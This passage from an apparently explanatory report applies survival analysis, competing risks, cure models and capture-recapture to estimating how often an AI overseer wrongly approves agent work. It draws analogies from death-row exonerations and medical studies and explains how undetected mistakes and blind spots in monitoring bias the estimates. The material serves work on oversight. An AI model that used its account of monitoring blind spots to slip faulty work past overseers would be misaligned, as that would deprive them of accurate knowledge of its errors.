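The averages in the table above allow a rough check of the Kaplan-Meier figure. Multiplying the size of each group by its mean time on death row gives about 64,000 prisoner-years, so the 107 exonerations occurred at a rate of 1.7 per 1,000 prisoner-years. At that rate, about 3.5% of prisoners would be exonerated within 21.4 years. The Kaplan-Meier figure is somewhat higher because it allows the rate to vary over time.

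The 4.1% is an estimate of the share of defendants who would have been exonerated if all of them had stayed on death row for 21.4 years, with lawyers and courts examining their cases throughout. In reality, most left much sooner. According to Gross, whom DPIC quotes, courts had sentenced nearly 8,500 people to death since 1973, and 138 of them had been exonerated. By his account, an error rate of 4.1% implies that about 350 were innocent, so more than 200 remained undiscovered. He believes most of these undiscovered innocent people are serving life sentences.

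### Exits related to innocence

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is right only if the people who leave observation resemble those who stay. *Introduction to clinical research based on modern epidemiology* states that patients censored at a given time should be representative of those still at risk. Prisoners whose follow-up stopped because the study ended in 2004 plausibly meet this condition, since the end date had nothing to do with their guilt. Gross and colleagues think prisoners who died by suicide or of natural causes also meet it.

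Execution and resentencing, the other ways of leaving death row, are probably related to innocence. Courts and governors examine a case most closely as the execution approaches, so executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent than those who remain. Prisoners resentenced to life are probably more likely to be innocent, because officials consider doubts about guilt when deciding whether to reduce a sentence. Treating executed prisoners as average makes the estimate too high. Doing the same with resentenced prisoners, who were nearly three times as numerous, makes it too low.

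To see how much this could matter, the authors used competing-risks analysis. A competing risk is an event that prevents the event of interest from happening or changes its chances. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* illustrates the problem with ten invented patients. Five of them reach a stable condition within a week, on days 2, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Two die, on days 3 and 5, and three are still unstable on day 7. Half of the patients therefore became stable. A Kaplan-Meier calculation that censors the two deaths gives

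1 − (8/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4) = 57%

The 57% is the share of patients who would recover if nobody died, assuming the two patients who died would have recovered like the rest. The 50% is the cumulative incidence, the share of patients who actually recover. When some patients are also censored for ordinary reasons, the analyst calculates the cumulative incidence by multiplying the hazard of recovery at each date by the share of patients who have not yet recovered or died, then adding up the results.

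Gross and colleagues calculated three cumulative incidences at 21.4 years after conviction:

- exoneration under threat of execution: 2.2% (1.7% to 2.7%)
- execution: 23.8% (22.3% to 25.3%)
- resentencing: 48.3% (46.7% to 50.0%)

The 2.2% would be the full exoneration rate only if none of the executed or resentenced prisoners could ever have won exoneration by staying on death row. The authors kept that assumption for the executed prisoners, which is deliberately cautious. For the resentenced ones they assumed twice the average chance:

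2.2% + (0 × 23.8%) + (2 × 2.2% × 48.3%) ≈ 4.4%

The rounded figures here give 4.3%, while the paper reports 4.4%, with an interval of 3.4% to 5.3%. The paper then works backwards and finds that the result would equal the original 4.1% if resentenced prisoners had 1.77 times the average chance. It considers twice the average reasonable, so it calls 4.1% conservative.

A factor of 1.77 is a weaker claim about resentenced prisoners than it sounds. The average it multiplies is only 2.2%, which is low because so many people left death row early. The factor therefore implies that about 3.9% of resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated if they had stayed on death row, slightly less than the estimate for everyone.

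Still, the factor is a judgement, and the interval of 3.4% to 5.3% accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the factor is wrong. If resentenced prisoners had exactly the average chance of 2.2%, the total would be about 3.3%. There are good reasons to think that doubtful cases leave death row more often, but much of the evidence is anecdotal. The check shows that the estimate does not fall drastically under different assumptions about exits, but it cannot show which assumption is true.

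### Guilty exonerees and innocent people never cleared

The estimate also depends on exoneration being a good sign of innocence. Gross and colleagues knew of one person on the list who later proved to be guilty and no longer appears on it. In their simulations, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.7% if one in ten exonerated prisoners were guilty, and to 3.3% if one in five were. The reduction is proportional to the share who are guilty, so readers can easily adjust the estimate for a different share.

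An opposite error comes from innocent prisoners whom nobody ever clears. The authors assumed that every innocent person who stayed under threat for 21.4 years had someone pursue their case and won. This is plainly too generous to the courts, and it makes the estimate too low. (Mistakes that no amount of scrutiny finds need a separate treatment.)

According to the paper, the second error is probably the larger one, because 216 people had spent more than 21.4 years on death row, while only 107 had been exonerated under threat. But group size alone doesn't settle this. If one in twenty of the 216 were innocent, that would be 11 people, about the same number as if one in ten of the 107 were guilty. The better argument is that American courts make it very hard for a convicted person to prove innocence, so mistaken exonerations should be rarer than missed ones.

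Gross and colleagues do not extend the 4.1% even to other capital murders. In studies they cite, fewer than half of the people convicted of capital murder were sentenced to death (49% in Missouri and 29% in Philadelphia). Interviews with jurors suggest that lingering doubt about guilt is the strongest predictor of a life sentence. Gross and colleagues conclude that innocent people must be more common among those sentenced to life, where almost nobody looks for them.

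### Which approvals stay under close scrutiny

In AI oversight, the approvals most like death sentences are those for work that people keep using or checking. Customers run the code in a popular product every day, and accountants reconcile payments against bank statements. Far fewer people will ever check a one-off analysis or a script for a cancelled project. An operator can follow the death-row study by estimating the error rate for closely watched approvals and censoring each one when the close watching stops. The result is the share of these approvals that would be found mistaken if they all stayed under that level of scrutiny.

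The rule for borderline exonerations is also worth copying. If a user reports a fault on Monday, the team deletes the code on Tuesday and an engineer confirms the fault on Friday, the discovery should count, because the process that led to it began while the code was in use. The operator would date the discovery to Tuesday, the last day the code was under observation.

A reviewer who has doubts about a change may also act like the jurors, approving it only for a test environment, where few people use it. The approvals for wider use, which are watched more closely, would then have fewer faults than the rest, so their error rate would underestimate the rate for the whole set. Estimating a separate rate for the test environment is better than assuming that the two rates are similar.

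Researchers have begun to apply survival analysis to code written by AI agents. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line of code added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later change altered or removed it or the study ended. By the end, 76% of the agents' lines were still unchanged, compared with 66% of the lines written by people, but the agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change. A Cox model that compared lines within the same project showed no clear difference (hazard ratio 1.11, 0.85 to 1.45).

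Bug fixes, however, had changed more of the agents' lines within 180 days (4.0%) than of the human ones (2.7%). These are cumulative incidences, with all other changes to a line counted as competing events. If a developer removes a faulty line while rewriting a feature, the line never receives a bug fix, and nobody records that it was faulty. The 4.0% is therefore closer in kind to the death-row study's 2.2% than to its 4.1%.

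Medical statisticians generally prefer cumulative incidence when competing events are common. In an example from Barenbrug and colleagues, 19% of patients stop taking a drug because of side effects within ten years, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 27%. They consider 27% an overestimate, since a patient who has already stopped because the drug failed can no longer stop because of side effects. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes the Kaplan-Meier figure as the risk "as if nothing else could happen before".

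That hypothetical is often the more useful quantity for an overseer's mistakes. An approval that was wrong in March is still wrong after someone deletes the code in April, even though nobody will now discover it. An operator should use the cumulative incidence to predict next year's incident reports, but to estimate how often the overseer errs, they should start with the Kaplan-Meier estimate and then examine the cases that left observation.

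### What counts as a discovery in code

Most changes to approved code do not correct a mistake. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and classified each later change by purpose. Bug fixes and other corrections made up 35.6% of the changes to agents' code and 32.5% of the changes to human code. An operator who counted every change as a discovered mistake would overstate the number discovered nearly threefold.

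The result can depend on how changes are classified. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared simple keyword rules and three language models with human labels for the same changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models scored 0.69 to 0.72 and the keyword rules 0.38. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the finding that agents' code needs more corrections depended on which classifier they used. Xia and Miller had checked their classifier against 100 hand-labelled changes and found agreement of 0.94, so the finding may well hold for their projects, but it needs confirming elsewhere.

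Lines of code also change in groups. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 code submissions, one with 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later and 99 with ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% when counted by line but 1% when counted by submission. An overseer usually approves a submission as a whole, so the overseer's mistakes are most naturally counted by submission.

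Approvals may not be independent of one another. If an agent copies one faulty template into fifty changes, the overseer may approve all fifty, and a single complaint may then expose them together. Treating them as fifty separate discoveries makes the confidence interval far too narrow. In the follow-up study, 15 of 22 ways of analysing the data across projects indicated that the coding agent Devin's code changed sooner than human code when lines were treated as independent. Only 3 did after allowing for similarity within each project, which is no more than chance would produce.

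### Exits that depend on faults

An operator should list the ways in which approvals leave observation and ask of each whether faulty approvals leave more often than sound ones.

| Exit | Unrelated to faults if | Related to faults if | Estimate is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted code | A scheduled clean-up removes it | Developers discard code that works badly | Too low |
| Expired logs | All logs expire at the same age | Engineers keep the logs of suspicious cases | Too high |
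| Retired system | A planned replacement arrives | Complaints bring the retirement forward | Too low |
| End of monitoring | The budget runs out | An extra check has found nothing wrong | Too high |

Developers who discard bad code without reporting it resemble the judges who move doubtful cases off death row. The extra check resembles the close review before an execution, since cases that pass are less likely than average to be mistakes. Uniform log expiry causes no bias, but if all logs are deleted after 90 days and nobody can trace a mistake without them, the operator can estimate the discovery rate only up to 90 days.

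Customers can also leave for reasons related to the errors. Barenbrug and colleagues describe patients who respond poorly to a drug and transfer to another hospital, where researchers lose track of them. These patients would have been more likely than others to stop taking the drug. Similarly, a customer who gets bad results from an AI system may cancel the service without filing a complaint.

Weighting can correct the estimate if the operator has recorded how the approvals that drop out of follow-up differ from those that remain. Suppose the overseer approves 400 prototypes and 600 production changes. In the first quarter, 8 of the prototypes and 3 of the production changes prove wrong. The developers then delete 292 prototypes, leaving 100 prototypes and 597 production changes in follow-up. In the second quarter, 2 more prototypes and 3 more production changes prove wrong.

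Pooling everything, the Kaplan-Meier rate is

1 − (1 − 11/1,000) × (1 − 5/697) = 1.8%

This estimate is too low because prototypes have a higher hazard and most of them have left the sample. The 100 that remain have to represent the 392 that were unchallenged at the end of the first quarter, so each counts 3.92 times. The second quarter then has 10.84 weighted discoveries among 989 weighted approvals, and the cumulative rate becomes 2.2%. Calculating a separate rate for each kind and averaging the rates, weighted by the original number of each kind, gives the same answer.

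Statisticians call this inverse probability of censoring weighting. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* tested a related form of weighting on simulated patients and found that it reduced the bias, while the raw proportion tended to understate how often growths came back. Neither technique corrects for differences that nobody recorded. If the developers deleted the prototypes that they privately thought worst, the surviving 100 are better than the 292 they represent, and the 2.2% estimate is still too low.

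For unrecorded differences, the operator can do what Gross and colleagues did and try several assumptions. In the four-quarter example, 58% of the approvals left early, so

cumulative rate = 2.2% + 58% × p

where p is the chance that one of them would have proved wrong by the end of the year. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 3.07% corresponds to a p of about 1.5%. If p were twice that, the rate would be 3.9%.

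The range narrows once the operator knows why each approval left observation. Suppose 380 of the 580 were too recent and 200 were deleted code. The operator can apply the 1.5% to the recent ones, since their age has nothing to do with their quality, and needs to guess only for the deleted code. If none of the deleted code would have proved wrong, the cumulative rate is 2.8%. If it would have proved wrong three times as often as the recent approvals, the rate is 3.7%. An operator who keeps copies of deleted code can have someone examine a random sample of it instead of guessing.

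## Mistakes that never surface and scrutiny that changes over time

Survival analysis estimates how many mistakes would surface if people kept watching every approval. Some wrong approvals would never surface, and discovery dates provide no information about how many. The dates are also hard to interpret when people change how hard they look for mistakes, or when the operator replaces the overseer every few months.

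### One plateau, many error shares

Write e for the error share of approvals and d for the surfacing probability. Let F(t) be the share of discoverable mistakes (wrong approvals that surface sooner or later) that do so within time t of approval. Then

cumulative discovery rate = e × d × F(t)

As time passes, F(t) approaches 1 and the curve levels off at e × d. Suppose it levels off at 3%. For every 1,000 approvals, any of these could be true:

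| Error share e | Surfacing probability d | Wrong approvals | Surface eventually | Stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 6% | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 270 |

The operator's log would contain the same 30 discoveries on the same dates in all three cases. Following a million approvals instead of 1,000 would narrow the confidence interval around 3% but would not help the operator choose between the rows. The operator can conclude from the plateau only that e is at least 3%, because d cannot exceed 1.

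Gross and colleagues' estimate of 4.1% for death sentences assumes that d is 1 after 21.4 years under threat of execution. The error share would be 5.1% if d were 0.8, and 8.2% if d were 0.5. To learn d, an operator has to re-check a random sample of approvals without waiting for mistakes to surface.

### Cure models and how long to watch

Even the product e × d can take years to measure. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a treatment cures some patients for good, and they use a mixture cure model:

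S(t) = 1 − p + p × S0(t)

For patients, 1 − p is the cured share, and S0(t) is the share of uncured patients who have not relapsed by time t. For approvals, p equals e × d, and S0(t) is the share of discoverable mistakes still undiscovered at time t. The "cured" approvals are the sound ones plus the wrong ones that nobody will discover, so this model can't separate e from d either, but it can help an operator judge whether the curve has levelled off.

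That requires follow-up to run past the time by which every uncured patient would have relapsed. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that otherwise a patient who is still well at the end may be cured or may relapse later, and the data look the same either way. Its main example is a trial arm with 261 leukaemia patients and up to 7.3 years of follow-up. The last relapse, death or treatment failure came at 4.6 years, after which the estimated share of patients free of these events stayed at 32.7%. The fitted model puts the cured share at 32.2% and implies that 0.2% of the uncured patients were still free of these events at the end.

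When the tutorial cuts the same data off at one year, the curve is still falling. According to the fitted model, 28% of the uncured patients would still be event-free at that point. Treating the height of the curve as the cured share would therefore give about 51%, which is too high. The same error with an overseer would make the estimate of e × d too small.

One rule in the tutorial accepts a cure model only if S0 divided by S is below 0.05 at the end of follow-up. For an overseer, S stays close to 1 because few approvals are ever found wrong, so the rule amounts to waiting until about 95% of the discoverable mistakes have surfaced. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the wait. The analyst chooses what share may remain undiscovered and finds the time at which the fitted S0(t)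 falls to that level. For the leukaemia patients, this gives about 2.9 years for 5% and 5.0 years for 1%.

The calculation depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data, and Silva-Resende and colleagues warn that the curve can plateau while late events are still to come. Suppose an overseer misses both crashes, which users report within six weeks, and wrong figures, which surface at the annual audit. By month six, the curve has been flat for months. A smooth curve fitted to the crash reports would suggest that follow-up was long enough, but the audit would then reveal a second batch of mistakes. Before trusting a flat stretch, the operator should check which detection channels have had time to reveal mistakes.

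*Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a finding by Cabral, Minku and colleagues that software defects took from one day to more than 11 years to be discovered, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Researchers who train models to predict which changes are faulty usually label a change "clean" if no defect has appeared within a waiting time. Cabral and colleagues thought 90 days was a good compromise, since a longer wait means training on older code. But where the median delay is 90 days, half of the discoverable defects are first labelled "clean". *IRJIT* (2022) tests one such predictor and lets the label change if a defect is found after the waiting time.

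### What fraud cases can reveal about detection

Tax authorities also have incomplete labels. An audit can confirm that a firm committed fraud, but a firm without a confirmed fraud may be honest, or nobody may have audited it, or the auditors may have missed something. Statisticians call such data positive-unlabelled. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, model audits of firms in the Greek energy market. In the notation used here, their model says that for a firm with given characteristics

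chance of a confirmed fraud = d × chance of fraud

This is e × d again, one firm at a time. The differences between firms help if some kind of firm is almost certain to be fraudulent. Let q be the highest rate of confirmed fraud among any kind of firm, and suppose that at least a share 1 − δ of that kind really is fraudulent. Then

q ≤ d ≤ q / (1 − δ)

If δ is zero, the two limits meet and d equals q. The false-negative rate, 1 − d, is then known exactly.

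An operator might get such a group by luck. Suppose the maker of a software library announces that one of its functions returns wrong results. The operator finds that users had complained about 40% of the old approved changes that relied on it. If every one of those changes was faulty, d is 40%, and a plateau of 3% implies an error share e of 7.5%. If the operator is sure only that at least 80% were faulty, d is between 40% and 50%, and e is between 6% and 7.5%. If the operator has no idea how many were faulty, d could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and e anywhere from 3% to 7.5%.

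All these figures assume that every kind of mistake is equally likely to surface. That is a strong assumption, because users notice deleted files much sooner than wrong numbers. If faults from the broken function were easier to notice than most, a surfacing probability of 40% is too high for the other mistakes, and the error share is above 7.5%.

Without a group of near-certain cases, the estimate can be poor even when d is the same for everyone. Bourazas and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 400 cases, each with 45 frauds, of which 15 stayed hidden, so the true false-negative rate was one third. On average, their model estimated the rate at 0.187 and the number of hidden frauds at about 7. Its intervals for the rate contained the true value in only 47% of the datasets. The prior distribution, which represents the researchers' assumptions before seeing any data, had a mean of 0.238, so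 the data moved the estimate further from the truth.

It did much better at ranking cases by risk, because multiplying every score by the same d leaves their order unchanged. The tax authority had already reinspected two of the six real firms with the highest scores and found both noncompliant. An operator could use such a model to decide which approvals to look at first, without relying on its estimate of how many are wrong.

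### Delays on a list of known incidents

An operator with a record of every approval can treat those not yet found wrong as censored. This doesn't work with only a list of surfaced incidents, because an approval enters the list only when somebody finds it wrong. This is right truncation, and Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, warn against confusing it with censoring. Right truncation makes delays look too short because the slow cases are not on the list yet. The average delay of 10.1 years for death-row exonerations has this bias.

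The bias is worst when volume is growing, because recent cases then dominate the list. Suppose an AI system's use doubles every quarter, and the approvals of four successive quarters contain 10, 20, 40 and 80 discoverable mistakes. Of these, 40% surface in the quarter of approval, 30% one quarter later, 20% two quarters later and 10% three quarters later. At the end of the fourth quarter the list looks like this:

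| Quarter of approval | Same quarter | 1 later | 2 later | 3 later | Surfaced so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | | | 28 |
| 4 | 32 | | | | 32 |

The true average delay is one quarter. The average on the list is 0.41 quarters. With steady volume it would have been 0.67.

Insurers have long dealt with this problem, because they must set money aside for accidents that have happened but that customers have yet to report. The remedy that Hiabu, Hofman and Pittarello (2023), in *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies*, build on is to run time backwards, starting from the longest delay. At each step the analyst uses only the rows old enough to show that delay:

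- Row 1 could show a delay of three quarters. One of its 10 mistakes took that long, so 90% surfaced within two quarters.
- Rows 1 and 2 could show a delay of two. Of the 27 mistakes there that surfaced within two quarters, 21 did so within one. That gives 90% × 21/27 = 70%.
- Rows 1 to 3 could show a delay of one. Of the 49 that surfaced within one quarter, 28 did so in the quarter of approval. That gives 70% × 28/49 = 40%.

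These are the true percentages. Dividing each row's count by the share that has had time to surface gives 10/1, 18/0.9, 28/0.7 and 32/0.4, which add up to 150 mistakes. The list holds 88, so 62 have yet to surface.

The method needs a known maximum delay, and Hiabu and colleagues require the dates in the data to span a longer period than that maximum. If some mistakes take two years to surface, the first row is incomplete. The 150 then covers only mistakes that surface no more than three quarters after the quarter of approval, and nobody could tell from the list that others are missing. Very fast growth is also a problem. For epidemics, Charniga and colleagues recommend a related correction that divides the probability of each delay by the probability of observing any delay before the cut-off date. They report that it estimated the mean delay poorly in simulations with very rapid growth and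 long delays.

### New tools and old decisions

The probability that a mistake surfaces depends on who is looking and with what tools. Within a few years, DNA testing exposed mistakes in both old and recent rape convictions. Stronger AI models are now exposing mistakes in old code. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in software that had been through millions of hours of automated testing. The news site LWN notes in *Firefox* that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

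The effect is large enough to show up in public statistics. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations, including Microsoft and Google. The count for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the announcement of Mythos Preview. In a follow-up, Epoch AI (2026) attributes some of the rise to easier discovery and suggests that more people may also have been looking. It also revises the earlier monthly high from 440 to about 490, because organisations had kept amending their past reports.

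A new tool can show that an old plateau underestimated the error share. Suppose an operator's curve has levelled off at 3%, and a stronger model then rereads all the old logs and finds genuine mistakes in another 2% of the approvals. The error share is therefore at least 5%, and the surfacing probability under the old channels was at most 60%. The curve had levelled off because those channels had found nearly all the mistakes they could.

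Scrutiny can also fall. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study in which staff actively monitored the 48 patients for only one year. The full data, which ran to 1.6 years, showed little sign of a cured group. When the researchers ended follow-up at one year, they reached the opposite conclusion. They suspected that reporting had changed when active monitoring stopped. An overseer's curve can flatten for the same reason if the operator does not censor approvals when close monitoring ends.

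Gradual changes in scrutiny are harder to handle. The discovery rate can vary with the age of an approval, with the calendar date and with the date of the approval itself, for instance because a new version of the overseer makes more mistakes. But these are linked:

age = calendar date − approval date

Take these discoveries per 1,000 approvals:

| Approved in | Same quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later |
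|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quarter 2 | 4 | 4 | |
| Quarter 3 | 8 | | |

Two explanations fit every number in the table. The overseer may be getting rapidly worse, with each quarter's approvals containing twice as many mistakes as the last, while scrutiny stays constant and a mistake's age has no effect on its chance of surfacing. Or the overseer's error rate may not have changed at all, while scrutiny doubles every calendar quarter and a mistake becomes half as likely to surface with each quarter of age.

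Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that infinitely many combinations of the three effects fit any such pattern, and that even data on the whole population would not help. Statistical models can return a single answer only by adding a constraint, and users often don't notice what it is.

The data do determine the sum of the age and calendar trends and the sum of the calendar and cohort trends, as Zhang and Ma (2026) set out in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*. In the table, the first sum is 0 doublings per quarter and the second is 1. An operator who is sure that scrutiny has not declined and that the overseer has not improved can conclude that the calendar trend is between 0 and 1, and so that the number of mistakes per 1,000 approvals has grown by a factor of between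 1 and 2 each quarter. Zhang and Ma used the same kind of reasoning to study who does not use the internet. They assumed, among other things, that non-use rises with age and falls over calendar time.

Only the straight-line trends are ambiguous in this way. If discoveries jump in the same week for approvals of every age, the cause is probably something that happened that week, and an operator who keeps a dated record of new tools and checks can identify it. To compare versions of the overseer, the operator can run one detector over all their logs at once, which gives every version the same scrutiny as long as the older logs are as complete as the newer ones.

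### Versions retired before their mistakes surface

Operators often replace an overseer before most of its mistakes have had time to surface. Suppose discovery times are exponential, meaning that an undiscovered but discoverable mistake has the same chance of surfacing every month, and that the median is nine months. The monthly rate λ is then ln 2 / 9, or 0.077. If a version gives approvals at a steady pace for T months, the share of its discoverable mistakes that have surfaced by the end is

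1 − (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT)

When a version is retired after one quarter of use, 10.7% of its discoverable mistakes have surfaced. Its first approvals have had three months, enough for 21% of their discoverable mistakes to surface, and its last ones have had no time. The share for the whole version reaches 55% nine months after retirement and 95% after about 37 months, by which time an operator who replaces the overseer every quarter will be twelve versions ahead.

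If three mistakes have surfaced when the version retires, the operator can divide by 0.107 to estimate 28 discoverable mistakes. The 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from about 6 to 82. The estimate would be 19 if the median were six months and 37 if it were twelve. A new version has too few discoveries to estimate the median, so the operator has to take it from older versions.

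Pooling versions in this way assumes that the new version's mistakes surface as quickly as the old version's did, which can fail because the new version is better. Suppose the old version left 100 discoverable mistakes, made up of 40 crashes and 60 wrong figures. By the time it retired, all the crashes and 6 of the wrong figures had surfaced, or 46% of the total. The new version catches all the crashes but misses the same 60 wrong figures, and again 6 have surfaced when it retires. Dividing 6 by 46% gives an estimate of 13 mistakes, so the operator would report a fall of 87% when the true fall was 40%.

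Keeping a separate curve for each kind of mistake would prevent this error. Giving each version its own discovery speed would not be enough if the model multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every delay, as Hiabu and colleagues' models do. Mistakes from different versions also have to be equally likely ever to surface. If the new version's mistakes are subtler and half as likely ever to surface, it will seem to make half as many as it does.

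### Scores in place of missing labels

Researchers who evaluate AI models on continuous streams of data also have to work with labels that arrive late or never. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, distinguish late labels from missing ones. A label is usable at a given time only if the case is ever labelled and the label has arrived by then. If neither the delay nor the choice of cases to label depends on the model's decision or on the truth, an estimate from the labelled cases alone is out of date but not biased. It becomes biased when, for example, a bank learns whether accepted borrowers repay their loans but never learns whether rejected applicants would have.

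They fill in each missing verdict with a calibrated score. A monitor's scores are calibrated if, for example, 3% of the approvals it rates as 3% likely to be wrong really are wrong. Suppose the overseer gave 1,000 approvals this month. Reviewers have settled 400 of them and found 4 wrong, and the scores of the other 600 average 3%. The interim estimate is 4 + (600 × 0.03) = 22 wrong approvals, or 2.2%. Each new verdict then replaces that approval's score.

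For this to work, among approvals with the same score, the chance that a label has arrived must not depend on whether the approval was wrong. Labels that come from surfacing violate this condition completely, because only wrong approvals ever surface. If the operator calibrates the monitor by counting every approval without a discovery as sound, the scores will estimate e × d instead of e. An average score of 3% would then be consistent with an error share of 3%, 6% or 30%, just as the plateau was.

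Prati and de Faria report that the correction is only partial when the delay depends on the label, because the labels that have arrived over-represent whichever class people confirm first. They also note that no one can validate the scores on cases that a model's decisions hide unless someone audits some of them. An operator who wants to use scores this way therefore has to calibrate them on approvals that someone checked regardless of whether a mistake had surfaced.

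## Estimating undiscovered mistakes from the overlap between detection channels

The overlap between two detection channels can sometimes show how many mistakes will never surface, which the dates on which mistakes surface cannot show. If users and auditors keep finding the same mistakes, there are probably few others, but there are probably many more if they rarely find the same one.

Capture-recapture turns this reasoning into an estimate. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some fish, tag them, release them and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Epidemiologists now use it to estimate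 how many patients are missing from disease registers, and software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same code.

### From two lists to a total

Suppose user reports have revealed 40 of an overseer's wrong approvals and an audit has revealed 30. Twelve are on both lists, so 58 are known. Let N be the unknown total, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that users and auditors find any given mistake. Then, roughly,

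n₁ = N × p₁ = 40 (found by users)

n₂ = N × p₂ = 30 (found by auditors)

m = N × p₁ × p₂ = 12 (found by both)

The third line multiplies the two chances, which is right only if the channels work independently. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both unknown chances:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Users had already found 12 of the 30 mistakes that auditors found, or 40%. If users find 40% of all mistakes, the 40 they found imply a total of 100, of which 42 are undiscovered. With 10,000 approvals, the error share is then 1%, while the raw count of 58 discovered mistakes gives 0.58%. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) credits the same derivation to the mathematician George Pólya, who published it in 1975 for two proofreaders reading the same text.

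Because m is in the denominator, small chance differences in it have a large effect. Chapman's version of the formula reduces the resulting bias:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 / 13 − 1 ≈ 97

The standard error is about 16, which gives a rough 95% interval of 65 to 129. This interval accounts only for chance variation and is valid only if the two lists meet the formula's assumptions.

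### What the formula assumes

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that combined hospital records with reports of side effects, lists the conditions it checked before using the method. All cases had to be real, both sources had to cover the same closed population over the same period, and records matched across the two lists had to refer to the same case. The sources also had to be independent, and all cases had to be equally likely to be recorded. The table shows how the estimate changes when one condition fails. In every row except the second, the overseer has made 100 mistakes.

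| What happens | Users | Auditors | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| Users report on March and April, auditors check April and May | 80 | 60 | 12 | 400 (true total 300) |
| Staff fail to match three of the shared mistakes | 40 | 30 | 9 | 133 |
| Users also complain about ten correct approvals | 50 | 30 | 12 | 125 |
| Support staff pass ten more user reports to the auditors | 40 | 40 | 22 | 73 |
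| Engineers fix 30 of the users' finds before the audit | 40 | 21 | 3 | 280 |
| Half the mistakes are easy to find and half are hard | 40 | 40 | 25 | 64 |

The first few failures have practical remedies. In the second row, each month has 100 mistakes, but only April's can be on both lists. Restricting both lists to April restores the original counts of 40, 30 and 12. Matching depends on the identifiers that tie each report to an approval. Each of the ten false complaints adds 2.5 to the estimate, so someone has to confirm every entry before it counts.

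Passing cases from one channel to another inflates the overlap, so a calculation that treats the channels as independent underestimates the total. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare such referrals to setting aside some fish from the first net and adding them to the second catch. They simulated a population of 200,000 people with three lists, and referred some people on the first two lists to the third. Treating the lists as independent gave an estimate of 154,400. An operator creates the same problem by sending a monitor's alerts to employees and then counting the employees' reports as a separate channel.

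Fixing mistakes between the two searches has the opposite effect and inflates the estimate. If engineers had fixed all 40 mistakes that users found, the auditors would have found about 18 of the remaining 60 and none of the original 40. The simple formula would then divide by zero. Chapman's version would return 41 × 19 / 1 − 1 = 778, but a single shared mistake among the 18 would have halved that. Auditors can avoid this problem by reading saved copies of the original actions.

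A small overlap makes the estimate imprecise even when nobody has fixed anything. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population*, which compared three sources of HIV cases, attributes its wide confidence interval to the low overlap between them.

### Easy and hard mistakes

The last row of the table is the hardest to repair. Suppose each channel finds an easy mistake with probability 0.7 and a hard one with probability 0.1, and there are 50 of each. Each channel then finds 35 easy mistakes and 5 hard ones. The expected overlap is 50 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24.5 easy mistakes and 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 hard ones, or 25 in all, and

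N = 40 × 40 / 25 = 64

Together, the two channels have found 55 different mistakes. The formula puts the number still undiscovered at 9, but the true number is 45. The estimate is too low because both channels find the easy mistakes, which makes the overlap large. This happens even though nobody has passed a case from one channel to the other and the two searches are independent for any particular mistake.

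Estimating easy and hard mistakes separately would give the right answer of 50 for each group. But the operator would have to know which mistakes were hard, and the estimate for the hard group would depend on the number of hard mistakes that both channels found, which would average only 0.5.

If each channel tends to find the mistakes the other misses, the estimate is too high. Suppose the auditors instead find 10% of the mistakes that are easy for users to find and 70% of the ones that are hard. The overlap falls to 7, and the estimate rises to 229. Only one channel has to be equally likely to find every mistake for this bias to disappear. If the auditors find each mistake with probability 0.4, the overlap is 16 and the estimate is exactly 100, however uneven the users' reports are.

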